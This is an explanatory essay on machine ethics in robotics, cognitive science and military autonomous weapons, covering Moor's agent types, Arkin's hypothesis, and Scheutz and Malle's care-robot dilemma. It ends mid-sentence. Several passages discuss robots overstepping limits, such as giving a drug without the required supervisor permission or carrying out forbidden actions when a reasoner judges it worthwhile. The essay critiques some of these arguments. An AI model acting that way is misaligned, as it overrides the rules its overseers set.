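# Machine ethics in robotics, cognitive science and military autonomous systems

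## What machine ethics is and which fields pursue it

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Its researchers come mainly from robotics, cognitive science, philosophy and defence research. They are concerned with machines that act for some time without a person directing each step, such as a care robot that gives out medicine, a driverless train or an armed drone. They call a machine an artificial moral agent if it makes or limits its own decisions on moral grounds. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious or that anyone could sensibly blame it for what it does.

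Driverless trains were an early example. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) imagined an out-of-control train with five railway workers on one track ahead and a child on the other, and asked whether we would want the software to consider who was on each track. Driverless trains at the time had no way to represent that difference.

### How it differs from computer ethics and safety engineering

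Machine ethics, as Allen and colleagues put it, extends the concern of computer ethics from what people do with their computers to what the machines themselves do. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) similarly distinguishes AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, from AI systems as subjects, where the ethics is for the systems themselves. Privacy, manipulation and biased decisions are mostly problems about objects. If a bank's software turns applicants away unfairly, the people who built it or chose to rely on it are at fault and have to change.

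Safety engineering is harder to distinguish from machine ethics. A toaster that catches fire is defective but not morally at fault. Allen and colleagues allow that a robot that does harm in ignorance may be just as blameless, but people are still hurt. They argue that complex machines are hard to predict, because hundreds of engineers contribute to them, different companies make the parts, and there may be nobody who fully understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. Designers cannot build in the right response to a situation they cannot foresee, so the machine has to recognise possible harm and choose its actions accordingly. A safety engineer might answer that an unpredictable machine should stay in the laboratory. Allen and colleagues partly concede this, since they want more human intervention in robots' decisions if artificial moral agents turn out to have clear limits.

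Wendell Wallach distinguishes operational morality from functional morality in the journalist Patrick Tucker's article *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (2014). A robot has operational morality when its operator can anticipate every situation it may meet and program a suitable response to each. It needs functional morality once it enters situations the operator can't always predict, because it then has to do some ethical reasoning of its own. Ordinary safety engineering covers operational morality well enough, and machine ethics is mostly about functional morality.

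### Moor's four kinds of agent

The usual terms for how far a machine goes in this direction come from the philosopher James Moor's *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), which sorts machines into four kinds. Most of the examples below come from his later essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders, though nothing in the robots relates to children.

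An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers have built a moral consideration into its hardware or program, usually as a safety feature. An autopilot, for example, helps keep passengers alive without representing why their lives matter.

An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about varied situations, works out what it should do, and can reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor imagined a robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and has to decide whom to help first.

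A full ethical agent makes the same sort of judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human. A robot of this kind would be a person, and Moor did not expect one in the foreseeable future, if at all.

Moor recommended explicit agents as the target for research because they are sophisticated enough to be interesting and useful, but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. The border between implicit and explicit agents is less clear than the definitions suggest. A robot with one hard-wired stop rule is clearly implicit, and one that looks up several principles and resolves conflicts between them is clearly explicit, but a robot that checks each action against a short list of prohibitions is harder to classify.

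### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) describes three approaches to programming an explicit agent. One case helps to tell them apart. In an interview published by Brown University, the psychologist Bertram Malle asked what a medical robot should do when a cancer patient begs for more morphine and the supervising doctor can't be reached.

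- Top-down: programmers write the rules and their order of priority into the robot, for instance that it must relieve pain but never exceed the prescribed dose.
- Bottom-up: programmers write no such rules, and train the robot on many cases, rewarding it when it chooses as experienced nurses would.
- Hybrid: the robot learns from cases how to judge pain and urgency, while a fixed rule still caps the dose.

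In top-down design, anyone can read the robot's rules, but applying them is difficult. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Lin and colleagues ask how a robot that obeyed this law would know that a surgeon holding a knife over a fallen soldier is not about to hurt him. They think a single instruction to bring about the best outcome wouldn't help much, since even the short-term effects of most actions are impossible to forecast accurately and the robot may run out of time. Roboticists have been more optimistic about this. *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, a post on Robohub, calls consequences the practical choice because a simulation can estimate them. Both views may be right, since nobody can compute all the effects of an action on everyone, but a robot in a corridor may only need to simulate its own next few moves.

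Bottom-up design needs a score to train towards, and "most moral" is hard to define without circularity. Lin and colleagues add that a trained network's choice of action comes with no explanation. In 2008 they also thought machine learning too rudimentary for a moral education, a judgement that is now badly outdated. Their point about explanation has held up better, and in 2020 Müller still described machine-learned patterns as typically opaque even to experts.

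Lin and colleagues favour a hybrid approach. For military robots in the near term, though, they fall back on something much closer to top-down design, which is to program in the laws of war and the mission orders and treat those as a stand-in for morality. This is slightly odd given how long they spend on the failings of rule lists, but they have practical reasons. The laws are already written down, and an early military robot would do a narrow job in a limited setting.

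### Three fields and their first grants

Roboticists want a machine that behaves acceptably in the physical world, with real sensors and limited time. Cognitive scientists want to understand how people behave morally, in enough detail to model it. Defence researchers want armed machines that stay within the law. Military research offices funded early projects in all three fields.

The earliest of these was a three-year US Army Research Office project that began in July 2006 under Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. According to its final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009), the project aimed to survey soldiers, policymakers, robotics researchers and the public on the use of lethal force by robots, and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller. The second aim led to the ethical governor, a component that blocks proposed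 attacks that break the rules. Arkin spent a tenth of his time on the project, working with three half-time graduate students and an undergraduate.

The US Navy's Office of Naval Research sponsored a 2008 study by Lin, Bekey and Abney at California Polytechnic State University. They examined the risks and ethics of military robots but did not build any. Congress had by then set a target that a third of ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, yet Lin, Bekey and Abney noticed that the Defense Department's roadmap for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". They proposed that a military robot should break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, a standard they called low but important.

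In 2014 the Office of Naval Research committed much more, $7.5 million over five years, to a team from Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Georgetown and Yale. Paul Bello, who directed the office's cognitive science programme, told Tucker that automation was advancing quickly and that the military did not want to be caught unprepared, as researchers had been by self-driving cars. He added that even unarmed robots may face moral decisions, such as whom to evacuate first in a disaster. Tufts University's project page, *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, sets out a plan to identify what human moral competence consists of, model it, and demonstrate robots that reason and act ethically.

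Malle's group at Brown was responsible for the human part of the work. In Malle's account, moral competence includes knowing a community's norms, following them, noticing when others break them, and having the vocabulary to justify an act or apologise for it. The group planned to study how people do these things, pass the findings to computer scientists, and then test whether people would trust the resulting robots' judgement or leave a relative in a robot's care.

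At Rensselaer, Selmer Bringsjord worked on the logic. According to Rensselaer's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, every decision would pass through a very fast ethical check, and the robot would start slower, deeper reasoning only if that check found a problem. In the article's example, a robot medic carrying urgent medication to a field hospital comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone. The robot must decide whether to stop and, if it does, whether it may apply traction that will cause intense pain but could prevent fatal bleeding.

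Malle warned against looking for a single "moral module" in the brain or in a robot, and expected a network of processes instead. Arkin's governor looks rather like such a module, since it is one component added to an existing control system.

### Weapons, the rules of war and deontic logic

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department uses nearly the same definition, which is quoted in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). There is no internationally agreed definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the American one depends on what the human operator does, with little regard to how sophisticated the weapon is. It can therefore exclude a remotely piloted drone and include a fairly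 simple weapon with no AI.

People often classify such systems by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person initiates each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine initiates the attack, and a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the individual attack. The US definition counts on-the-loop weapons as autonomous even though a person can override them. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 treats in-the-loop systems as current practice and the other two as future developments.

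The existing law of war applies whatever the arrangement, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Two of that law's rules matter most for machines. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only the combatants, but it does not forbid attacks on military targets that may unintentionally kill civilians nearby. Proportionality requires that such harm not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects.

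Lin and colleagues thought distinction would be harder for a robot than proportionality. But they read proportionality loosely, as a ban on using more force than the goal needs, which would permit clearing a hillside with artillery but not with a nuclear bomb. A machine that follows the legal rule would have to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, which have no common unit.

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when it may use force. They change from mission to mission, and commanders may make them stricter than the law but not looser.

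Deontic logic is a way of writing such rules so that a computer can reason with them. It adds to ordinary logic an operator O, where O(p) means that p is obligatory. An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, F(p) = O(not p), and permitted if it is not forbidden, P(p) = not O(not p). Software can then derive whether an action is allowed, in steps that a person can check. The standard form of the logic handles conflicting duties poorly. If the robot medic must deliver the medication without delay and must also stop for the Marine, the logic treats the two duties as a contradiction, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Researchers have to add priorities or exceptions to get a usable answer.

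### What each kind of evidence can establish

A philosophical argument can show that a reason for or against moral machines holds if its premises are true, but not that anyone can build such a machine. A working prototype shows that a design is feasible in the conditions where its builders ran it, often with a few robots in an uncluttered room.

A formal proof can establish that a program follows its specification in every case the model covers. The proof remains valid but does not prevent a bad outcome if the specification is morally mistaken or the camera system misidentifies a civilian as a soldier.

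Surveys and experiments with people show what people accept or expect. Allen and colleagues mention philosophers' standard complaint that relying on such findings confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have, though they think it premature to leave psychology out. Tests of machines measure performance on the cases tested. The record of weapons in use is the only evidence from war, but it is patchy. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far a human was involved in a particular attack.

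Good results on all of these would still not settle whether it is appropriate to let a machine make a decision. Moor separates that question from whether the machine is competent to make it. A robot might be able to choose someone's next meal, for example, but that person could reasonably prefer to choose it herself.

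## The case for giving robots ethical decision-making

Roboticists, cognitive scientists and defence researchers each have their own argument for robots that reason about ethics. Machine ethicists have also given more general reasons, such as public trust, and critics have examined each of these.

### Robotics: repairing a robot's decision rule

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, starts from four premises:

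- Robots increasingly decide what to do without a person directing them.
- Almost any everyday decision can turn into one where somebody gets hurt, and designers cannot foresee all of these cases.
- The software with which robots choose their actions ignores moral considerations.
- Nobody is realistically going to ban autonomous robots.

He concludes that the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that can detect and resolve morally charged situations in human-like ways.

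His two examples for the second premise are hypothetical everyday accidents. In one, a cat jumps onto an idle robot vacuum cleaner, which starts up, and the cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. In the other, a warehouse robot stops suddenly when it senses a worker nearby, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. The robot's safety feature causes this second injury. Neither robot registers that it has hurt anyone, so neither can learn from the accident.

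Scheutz then considers the simplest possible decision rule, "in situation S, do action A", and supposes that A is morally wrong in S. He tries a series of changes to fix the rule.

1. The programmer gives the robot a list of forbidden acts, and it refrains from A if A is on the list. It may then do nothing at all, which could also be wrong.
2. The programmer adds doing nothing to the list. The robot now has to do something else, but that may be forbidden too.
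3. The robot picks the best permitted act. It sets aside everything on the list and chooses the remaining action with the highest utility, a number for how well an action serves its goals. If every option is on the list, there is nothing left to choose, so the robot does nothing, which the list forbids.
4. When nothing is permitted, the robot ignores the list and takes the action with the highest utility. But an ordinary utility score doesn't reflect how serious a wrong is, so a grave wrong could beat a trivial one. Some philosophers also hold that rights, such as the right to life, override any calculation of utility.
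5. The programmer builds moral costs and benefits into the utility score itself.

The last repair, a moral utility function, is much more ambitious, and Scheutz finds several problems with it. One is how to combine moral costs with ordinary ones. Suppose a robot finds a badly wounded person and can either carry her to hospital or call for help and wait. With invented numbers, say carrying her has a moral cost of 2 and waiting has a moral cost of 6, because she might die. If carrying her also uses 3 units of energy, the totals are 5 and 6, and the robot carries her. If she has the same injuries but is heavier, so that carrying her uses 5 units, the totals are 7 and 6, and the robot waits.

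One fix is to compare the options morally first and use energy only to break ties, though energy can matter morally too. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, for example, include staying charged among their eldercare robot's duties, since a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone. They do so in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of replies by eight machine ethicists and commentators.

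The robot may also lack information about how much harm an action would do, and gathering it can be dangerous. Scheutz imagines a military robot transporting wounded soldiers that receives a call from another soldier behind enemy lines. Making a detour to see how strong the enemy is would put its passengers at risk before it has decided whether to attempt the rescue. Some decisions must also be made too quickly for a long calculation.

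The sequence shows convincingly that a list of prohibitions is not enough for a robot with many possible tasks. It supports less strongly the claim that moral competence is the *only* way to reduce harm. The vacuum cleaner needed to detect the cat, but it could then have started slowly without understanding why cats matter. Scheutz sets perception aside to concentrate on decisions, but several of his examples are mainly failures of perception. A warehouse can also reduce harm by keeping people out of the robots' lanes.

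Scheutz has a stronger argument in cases where people disagree about what to do. Suppose a self-driving car can't brake in time for a boy who has run after his ball, and the only way to miss him is to hit a parked car with someone in it. He thinks no utility function will settle this, because the numbers it needs won't be available in time. He wants the robot to weigh principles and norms as people do. It isn't clear that this would reduce harm if people can't agree on which choice is less harmful, but it might at least let the robot justify its decision afterwards.

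### The care robot and the missing permission

Scheutz's other dilemma, which is similar to Malle's morphine case, involves a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It has to keep her pain as low as possible, and it must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning she is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug would be appropriate and have no side effects, but the wireless connection is down, so it must either give the drug without consulting the supervisor or let her suffer.

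Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, write the case in deontic logic, with O for obligation. The robot has two rules:

- If it has no permission, O(not give the drug).
- If the patient is in pain, O(give the drug).

The robot has no permission to give the drug, but the patient is in pain, so it is obliged both to withhold the drug and to give it. Scheutz and Malle suggest resolving the conflict with the principle, associated with Kant, that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Because the supervisor is unreachable, the robot's duty to obtain permission lapses. They then also let the robot drop the ban on medicating without permission, and keep a record of its reasoning to show the supervisor later.

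That second step doesn't follow. The robot cannot obtain permission, but it can withhold the drug, so "ought implies can" does not lift the ban on giving the drug without permission. A bank clerk who can't reach the manager has no duty to get her signature, but he still isn't entitled to pay out the money without it. The robot cannot both relieve the pain and obey the ban, and the principle does not settle which obligation takes priority. The robot needs some further reason for ranking pain relief above the rule, such as the rule's purpose.

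Scheutz suggests that a human carer would consider how bad the pain was, and might also be moved by empathy and by whether she could defend the decision afterwards. A simpler solution is for the supervisor to leave a standing instruction that the robot may give one dose if nobody answers within ten minutes. This would settle the case without any moral reasoning by the robot. Scheutz could reply that another unforeseen case will arise, perhaps a patient who is confused or has already taken something. His argument therefore depends heavily on how many such cases remain after careful planning, and he gives examples but no estimate.

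Scheutz and Malle had also begun to change DIARC, the Tufts group's robot control software. The component that carries out the robot's action scripts now receives a list of forbidden actions with each script. When it reaches a forbidden action, it searches for a permitted alternative, if necessary by using the robot's planner to generate a new plan. If it finds none, a moral reasoner evaluates whether refusing would be worse than acting. If so, the robot performs the forbidden action; otherwise, the script fails.

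They also let designers forbid outcomes without listing every action that might lead to them. The software then has to work out whether a goal implies a forbidden outcome, and without a limit that reasoning might never finish. All this handles Scheutz's early repairs quite well. The moral reasoner has to handle the hard part of the care robot's dilemma, but Scheutz and Malle treat it as an optional component and do not describe it.

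### Cognitive science: moral competence as something to model

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) propose that robots that care for or work with people need the abilities that make humans morally competent. They divide these abilities into four components, which the care robot can illustrate.

- **Norms, and the language and concepts to communicate about them.** The robot represents the rule about permission and understands words such as "forbidden" and "allowed".
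- **Moral cognition and affect.** It notices when someone breaks a norm, including itself, and judges who is to blame and how much. It also needs some model of emotions such as resentment, partly to predict how people will react.
- **Moral decision-making and action.** It makes plans that avoid forbidden acts, and it distinguishes harm that somebody intends from harm that is a side effect of a legitimate act.
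- **Moral communication.** It can explain to the supervisor why it gave the drug, and can understand her if she objects.

The list describes what people can do, but a robot may be useful without all of it. A robot that only fetches and carries probably has little use for degrees of blame. The fourth component would be more useful in the care robot, because a supervisor who hears the robot's reasons can correct its rules.

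Cognitive scientists also have a reason to build such models even if no one uses the robots. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *Right from Wrong* (2014), Malle's group had begun to turn a theory of blame into a form a computer could run, and to study when and why people voice moral criticism, such as blaming a friend for stealing a shirt.

The argument is that a theory of blame in ordinary words can be vague about how much intention counts compared with outcome, but a program won't run until somebody specifies this. Researchers can then give the same cases to the program and to people. If the program blames an accident as heavily as a deliberate injury and people don't, something is wrong with the theory or with the researchers' translation of it into code.

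In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) doubt that machine ethics can improve our understanding of human morality. They argue that people's moral judgements depend on emotion, evolutionary history and irrelevant details of the situation, and have little to do with ethical theories. We can therefore learn little about people from a machine that runs on an ethical theory. This is a good objection to a robot that calculates utility, but a poor one to Malle's project because that project begins with how people actually judge.

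Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, add that psychologists already learn from computer models, and that attempts to program ethics help test whether morality can be reduced to an algorithm. They also mention the Andersons' medical ethics program, which, according to the Andersons, extracted a previously unstated principle from experts' judgements.

Supporters of the modelling argument could acknowledge more often that a program that agrees with people about blame may still reach its verdicts in a different way, since different programs can give the same answers. The argument also supports building moral reasoners only in a laboratory. The roboticist Alan Winfield accepts this in Poulsen and colleagues' collection. He builds ethical robots to test theories of cognition and is sceptical about using them in the real world.

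### Defence: Arkin's hypothesis

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin hypothesizes that robots can become more ethical in battle than human soldiers, though not perfectly ethical, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. He assumes that wars will continue and that armies will eventually use autonomous robots in them. He argues that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the laws of war under the strain of combat, citing a US military survey of troops in Iraq and histories of earlier wars.

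He gives six reasons why robots might do better:

1. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
2. It may eventually have better sensors than people, including radar that penetrates walls.
3. Designers can leave out the fear, anger and frustration that lead soldiers to commit crimes.
4. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", where people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a probable factor in 1988, when the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.
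5. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
6. It can watch how everyone in a mixed team behaves and report violations. Soldiers might then commit fewer of them.

Several of these benefits don't require an autonomous weapon. A remote operator of an armed robot doesn't need to shoot first either and can use the same sensors, and an unarmed camera can record a war crime. Arkin has a partial answer, since he thinks distance makes it easier to kill without regret and points to abuses involving remotely piloted drones. Only speed and the lack of human emotions and biases favour autonomy in particular. Even for these, a fair test would compare the robot with a remote operator who has good software support, as well as with a frightened soldier on the ground.

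Arkin also lists twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, looting, recklessness and strategic advantage, and says these forms of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. This is reasonable for revenge. But when an army kills civilians for strategic advantage, the idea often comes from commanders, and an obedient robot could carry out the order without sharing the motive. To avoid this, the robot would have to be able to refuse the order. The list also includes accidental killing, and robots can kill civilians by accident too.

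He compares robots with soldiers but has evidence only about the soldiers. For robots, he has a research programme whose problems he calls "daunting". Researchers had to turn treaties into rules a machine could apply in real time, improve its ability to tell combatants from civilians, and make clear who was responsible for what it did. He wrote that it was too early to know whether the effort would succeed.

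To succeed, the robot would need more than ordinary safety features. A cautious threshold, such as firing only when it is nearly certain of the target, would help with distinction, but proportionality would still require a judgement about each attack. Arkin's hypothesis therefore requires explicit reasoning about legal rules, at least for robots that choose their own targets. It justifies letting them choose targets only if they perform better.

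### Is moral reasoning inevitable?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons machine ethicists commonly give for building robots that make moral decisions, and find all of them inadequate. They object to robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety without a person's input at the time. Formosa and Ryan answer their objections point by point and defend such robots for some jobs.

Some machine ethicists argue that robots with ethical decision-making are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is at risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but a human operator makes the decisions. They also think Scheutz's argument covers too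 many machines. If every machine that might cause harm needs moral reasoning, and harm includes leaking personal data, then an internet-connected kettle needs it too.

Formosa and Ryan agree with the critics about kettles and toasters, and they concede that inevitability is not in itself a reason in favour of anything. In Poulsen and colleagues' collection, the philosopher Fabio Fossa makes the better point that Corti only supports a human operator. If a company automated the whole emergency service, it would also hand over to the machine the moral decisions that operators now make. Winfield, however, sides with the critics. In 2019 he could cite only a handful of laboratory prototypes of explicit ethical agents, and he did not think their wider use was inevitable.

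Fossa is right that the moral side of a job doesn't disappear when a machine takes it over. But designers could settle many of the moral questions in advance, for instance by adopting the priorities that human operators already follow. Fossa's point is therefore a reason to consider ethics when automating a job, but it doesn't settle whether the machine should do any ethical reasoning itself.

### Preventing harm: when safety is not enough

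Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason to give robots ethical decision-making just to prevent harm. Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody proposes making those machines moral. They say a robot designed to prevent harm should be called "safe", because calling it "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

Formosa and Ryan think safety is not a sufficient guide for robots in three kinds of case. A robot may allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river beside it. It may have to choose between people, as a robotic triage nurse with too little medicine would. Or safety may conflict with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse her tablets. They argue that robots facing these cases need moral reasoning when asking a human would be too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Fossa describes a similar conflict in which a patient of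 sound mind decides to stop eating and die, but her care robot continues to feed her safely.

These cases show that a safe robot can act wrongly, but it is less clear that a robot must reason about ethics to act rightly. A rescue robot could pull people out of rivers because it is programmed to, and a triage robot could apply the hospital's protocol. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' collection, explains that a programmer can use ethical principles to write rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", which the robot then follows without representing the principles. He thinks this is enough for robots in a limited domain, including most care robots.

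Adam Poulsen's example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls and locks her out again if she is about to hit someone. He presents this as an ethical decision to respect her independence, with safety taking priority, though the same behaviour could come from a rule with one exception.

Formosa and Ryan's self-driving car raises the same difficulty. It counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is unavoidable, swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They classify it as an explicit ethical agent, but a critic could describe it as a car with a crash-avoidance rule. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call such machines.

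Preventing harm is still the strongest of these reasons for explicit ethical reasoning. As the number of relevant values and circumstances grows, a list of rules with exceptions becomes hard to write and harder to check. Unlike a lift, a care robot that has to balance pain, consent, medical orders and a family's wishes over several years is a plausible candidate for explicit reasoning.

### Complexity and restricted settings

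Critics also dispute Allen and colleagues' argument that complex robots need moral reasoning because they are so unpredictable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict the situations a robot can encounter. For example, nobody knew which move Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo would make next, but it could only place stones on a board.

That works less well for a car. Robbins later developed the idea as "envelopment", which means building a controlled environment around a machine, as in a dishwasher. For self-driving cars, it would mean special zones with machine-readable signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people everywhere else would still be exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous. Cars could also break down inside the zones, and a person or animal could still get in.

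Winfield rejects the argument from complexity for a different reason. He says that all robots are somewhat unpredictable because the world is, and that a robot with moral reasoning would need tougher testing than one without. Moral reasoning also adds software, which can itself go wrong in new situations. If a robot's behaviour is hard to predict, the sensible first steps are to limit where it works and how much damage it can do. Formosa and Ryan show that these limits won't always be enough. When they aren't, the case for moral reasoning is again that someone has to decide between conflicting values and there may be no time to ask a person.

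### Public trust

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the public would be trusting the algorithm, its designers, or the process used to develop it. They also find it inconsistent to promote moral robots on the grounds that robots are unpredictable and then expect people to trust them.

Formosa and Ryan don't strongly defend this reason. They distinguish trust that a machine will behave predictably from trust based on understanding why it acts as it does. Moral reasoning could reduce the first kind of trust and increase the second. An ordinary bomb goes off unless it malfunctions, but an autonomous weapon with ethical constraints might not go off if it detects a child. A care robot might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. They conclude that trust doesn't count for or against moral machines in general.

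Winfield thinks explanations matter more. An elderly woman should be able to ask her robot why it did something, or what it would do if she fell, and get a plain answer, so that over time she could learn to predict its behavior. Any care robot could explain itself this way, with or without moral reasoning. For robots that do reason morally, *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents* argues that people can sufficiently trust an opaque system in a narrow, well-defined task, but that general-purpose systems need much stronger interpretability requirements. Trust is therefore at most a reason to make robots easier to understand.

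### Preventing misuse

A robot with moral judgement might refuse to help a burglar. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond with two cases in which it is harder to judge whether refusing is right. In one, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car prevents it from starting. In the other, an elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine.

Formosa and Ryan point out that the breathalyser has already stranded the woman without considering her situation. A car that could consider it might do better. Poulsen disagrees and would never make a breathalyser a moral agent, because its whole purpose is safety and it could have to choose between two serious harms. An emergency override that also calls the police might be safer than either an ordinary breathalyser or one that makes ethical decisions, although someone would have to stop drunk drivers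 from abusing it.

The philosopher Erica Neely, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues' collection, thinks whether the robot should fetch the wine depends on what the robot is for. If it is simply a tool, like the grabber people use to reach a high shelf, it should fetch the glass. If the man has agreed to a robot that looks after his health, it should probably refuse, but perhaps not if he is dying and the aim is to keep him comfortable. Much of the answer therefore comes from an agreement people can make beforehand.

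Moral software can also create a new kind of misuse. Winfield and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than a line of code. Neely calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines, and it seems the weakest of the reasons listed. Preventing misuse makes more sense as a reason for purpose-specific limits and good security.

### Could machines be better at moral reasoning?

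Some machine ethicists have claimed that robots could surpass us morally, since they don't get tired or favour their relatives. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make three objections. We would need a standard of moral truth to call a machine morally better, and philosophers don't agree on one. Good moral judgement may require emotions. And people may lose the skill of making moral decisions if they leave those decisions to machines.

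Formosa and Ryan reply to the first objection with the example of a driver who has a split second to choose between hitting a child and hitting a tree. They argue that a person reacts by instinct, but a car's computer might have time to take moral considerations into account, which is better when lives are at stake. They say this requires no theory of moral truth. It still requires some standard for using the extra time well, because a fast calculation from bad principles could be worse than instinct.

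Rosas suggests a more modest standard. People already agree on much, including basic human rights, and when they act badly it is usually out of selfishness or group loyalty, not ignorance of the rules. A machine could therefore do better by applying agreed rules consistently. Arkin's hypothesis makes the same kind of claim about the laws of war, so the objection about moral truth barely applies to it. Researchers would have to test whether a particular machine does apply the rules better. Winfield said in 2019 that the existing prototypes were in no sense better moral reasoners than people.

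Formosa and Ryan note that emotions can mislead us as well as guide us, and that programmers may be able to copy the useful effects of an emotion such as guilt. They take the loss of moral skill more seriously, but argue that people would still have plenty of other chances to practise and could keep non-urgent decisions for themselves, using machines as advisers. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a wider shift in research towards such advisers, which help people think through moral problems but leave the decisions to them. An adviser offers much of the benefit of better reasoning in a hospital ethics meeting, but it can't help when a car is about to crash.

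### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think none of these reasons succeeds, so they call for a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, though academics could continue to study the issues. In 2019, Winfield thought a moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. The Andersons would not let machines act autonomously in domains where there is no consensus on the right behaviour.

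In *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, Herzog (2021) sees no significant direct threat in scientific work on moral machines but warns against using early versions for practical and economic purposes. In one thought experiment, he imagines a machine that copies a person's moral views and makes decisions for them. He argues that in an unregulated market, people who could not afford such a copy would be at a disadvantage.

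## The case against letting machines make moral decisions

Some objections to machines that make moral decisions depend on the technology's current limits. A drone that can't tell a farmer from a fighter today might be able to in a few years. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in separating these objections from ethical ones that would hold however capable the machines became.

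Critics have four main ethical objections: nobody would be responsible for what the machine did, being killed by a machine violates the victim's dignity, machines can't exercise moral judgement, and people who hand over moral decisions get worse at making them. The dignity objection is only about weapons, but the others apply to any machine that makes moral decisions. The responsibility objection is strongest in war.

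### Who is responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a machine causes harm and no person is fairly to blame. He had in mind machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Manufacturers can't predict what these machines will learn and operators can't control it, so Matthias thought it unjust to blame either.

The best-known version of the argument is about war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft understood the situation and had a reason to attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face one here, and his answer amounts to this argument:

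1. An army may use a kind of weapon only if some person is responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers aren't responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because her orders influence the machine's choice of target but don't determine it.
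4. The machine isn't responsible, because that would require punishment to make sense, and a machine can't suffer.
5. So an army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow defends premise 1 as the least respect we owe an enemy. He argues that dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and why they happened, and that the laws of war lose much of their force if there is nobody to prosecute.

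His premise 4 sets a strict standard for suffering. It wouldn't satisfy a grieving relative to hear that the robot had friction in its unoiled gears. If a machine really could suffer in a way that moved us, it would be a moral person and one of our soldiers, so sending it to war would no longer spare our soldiers' lives.

Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices that her commander doesn't fully control, but she doesn't understand enough to be responsible for them. He expects intelligent weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future, though he thought the weapons of 2007 were still similar to long-range artillery. He accepts that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to drop that requirement, since air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an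 enemy can jam the link to the operator.

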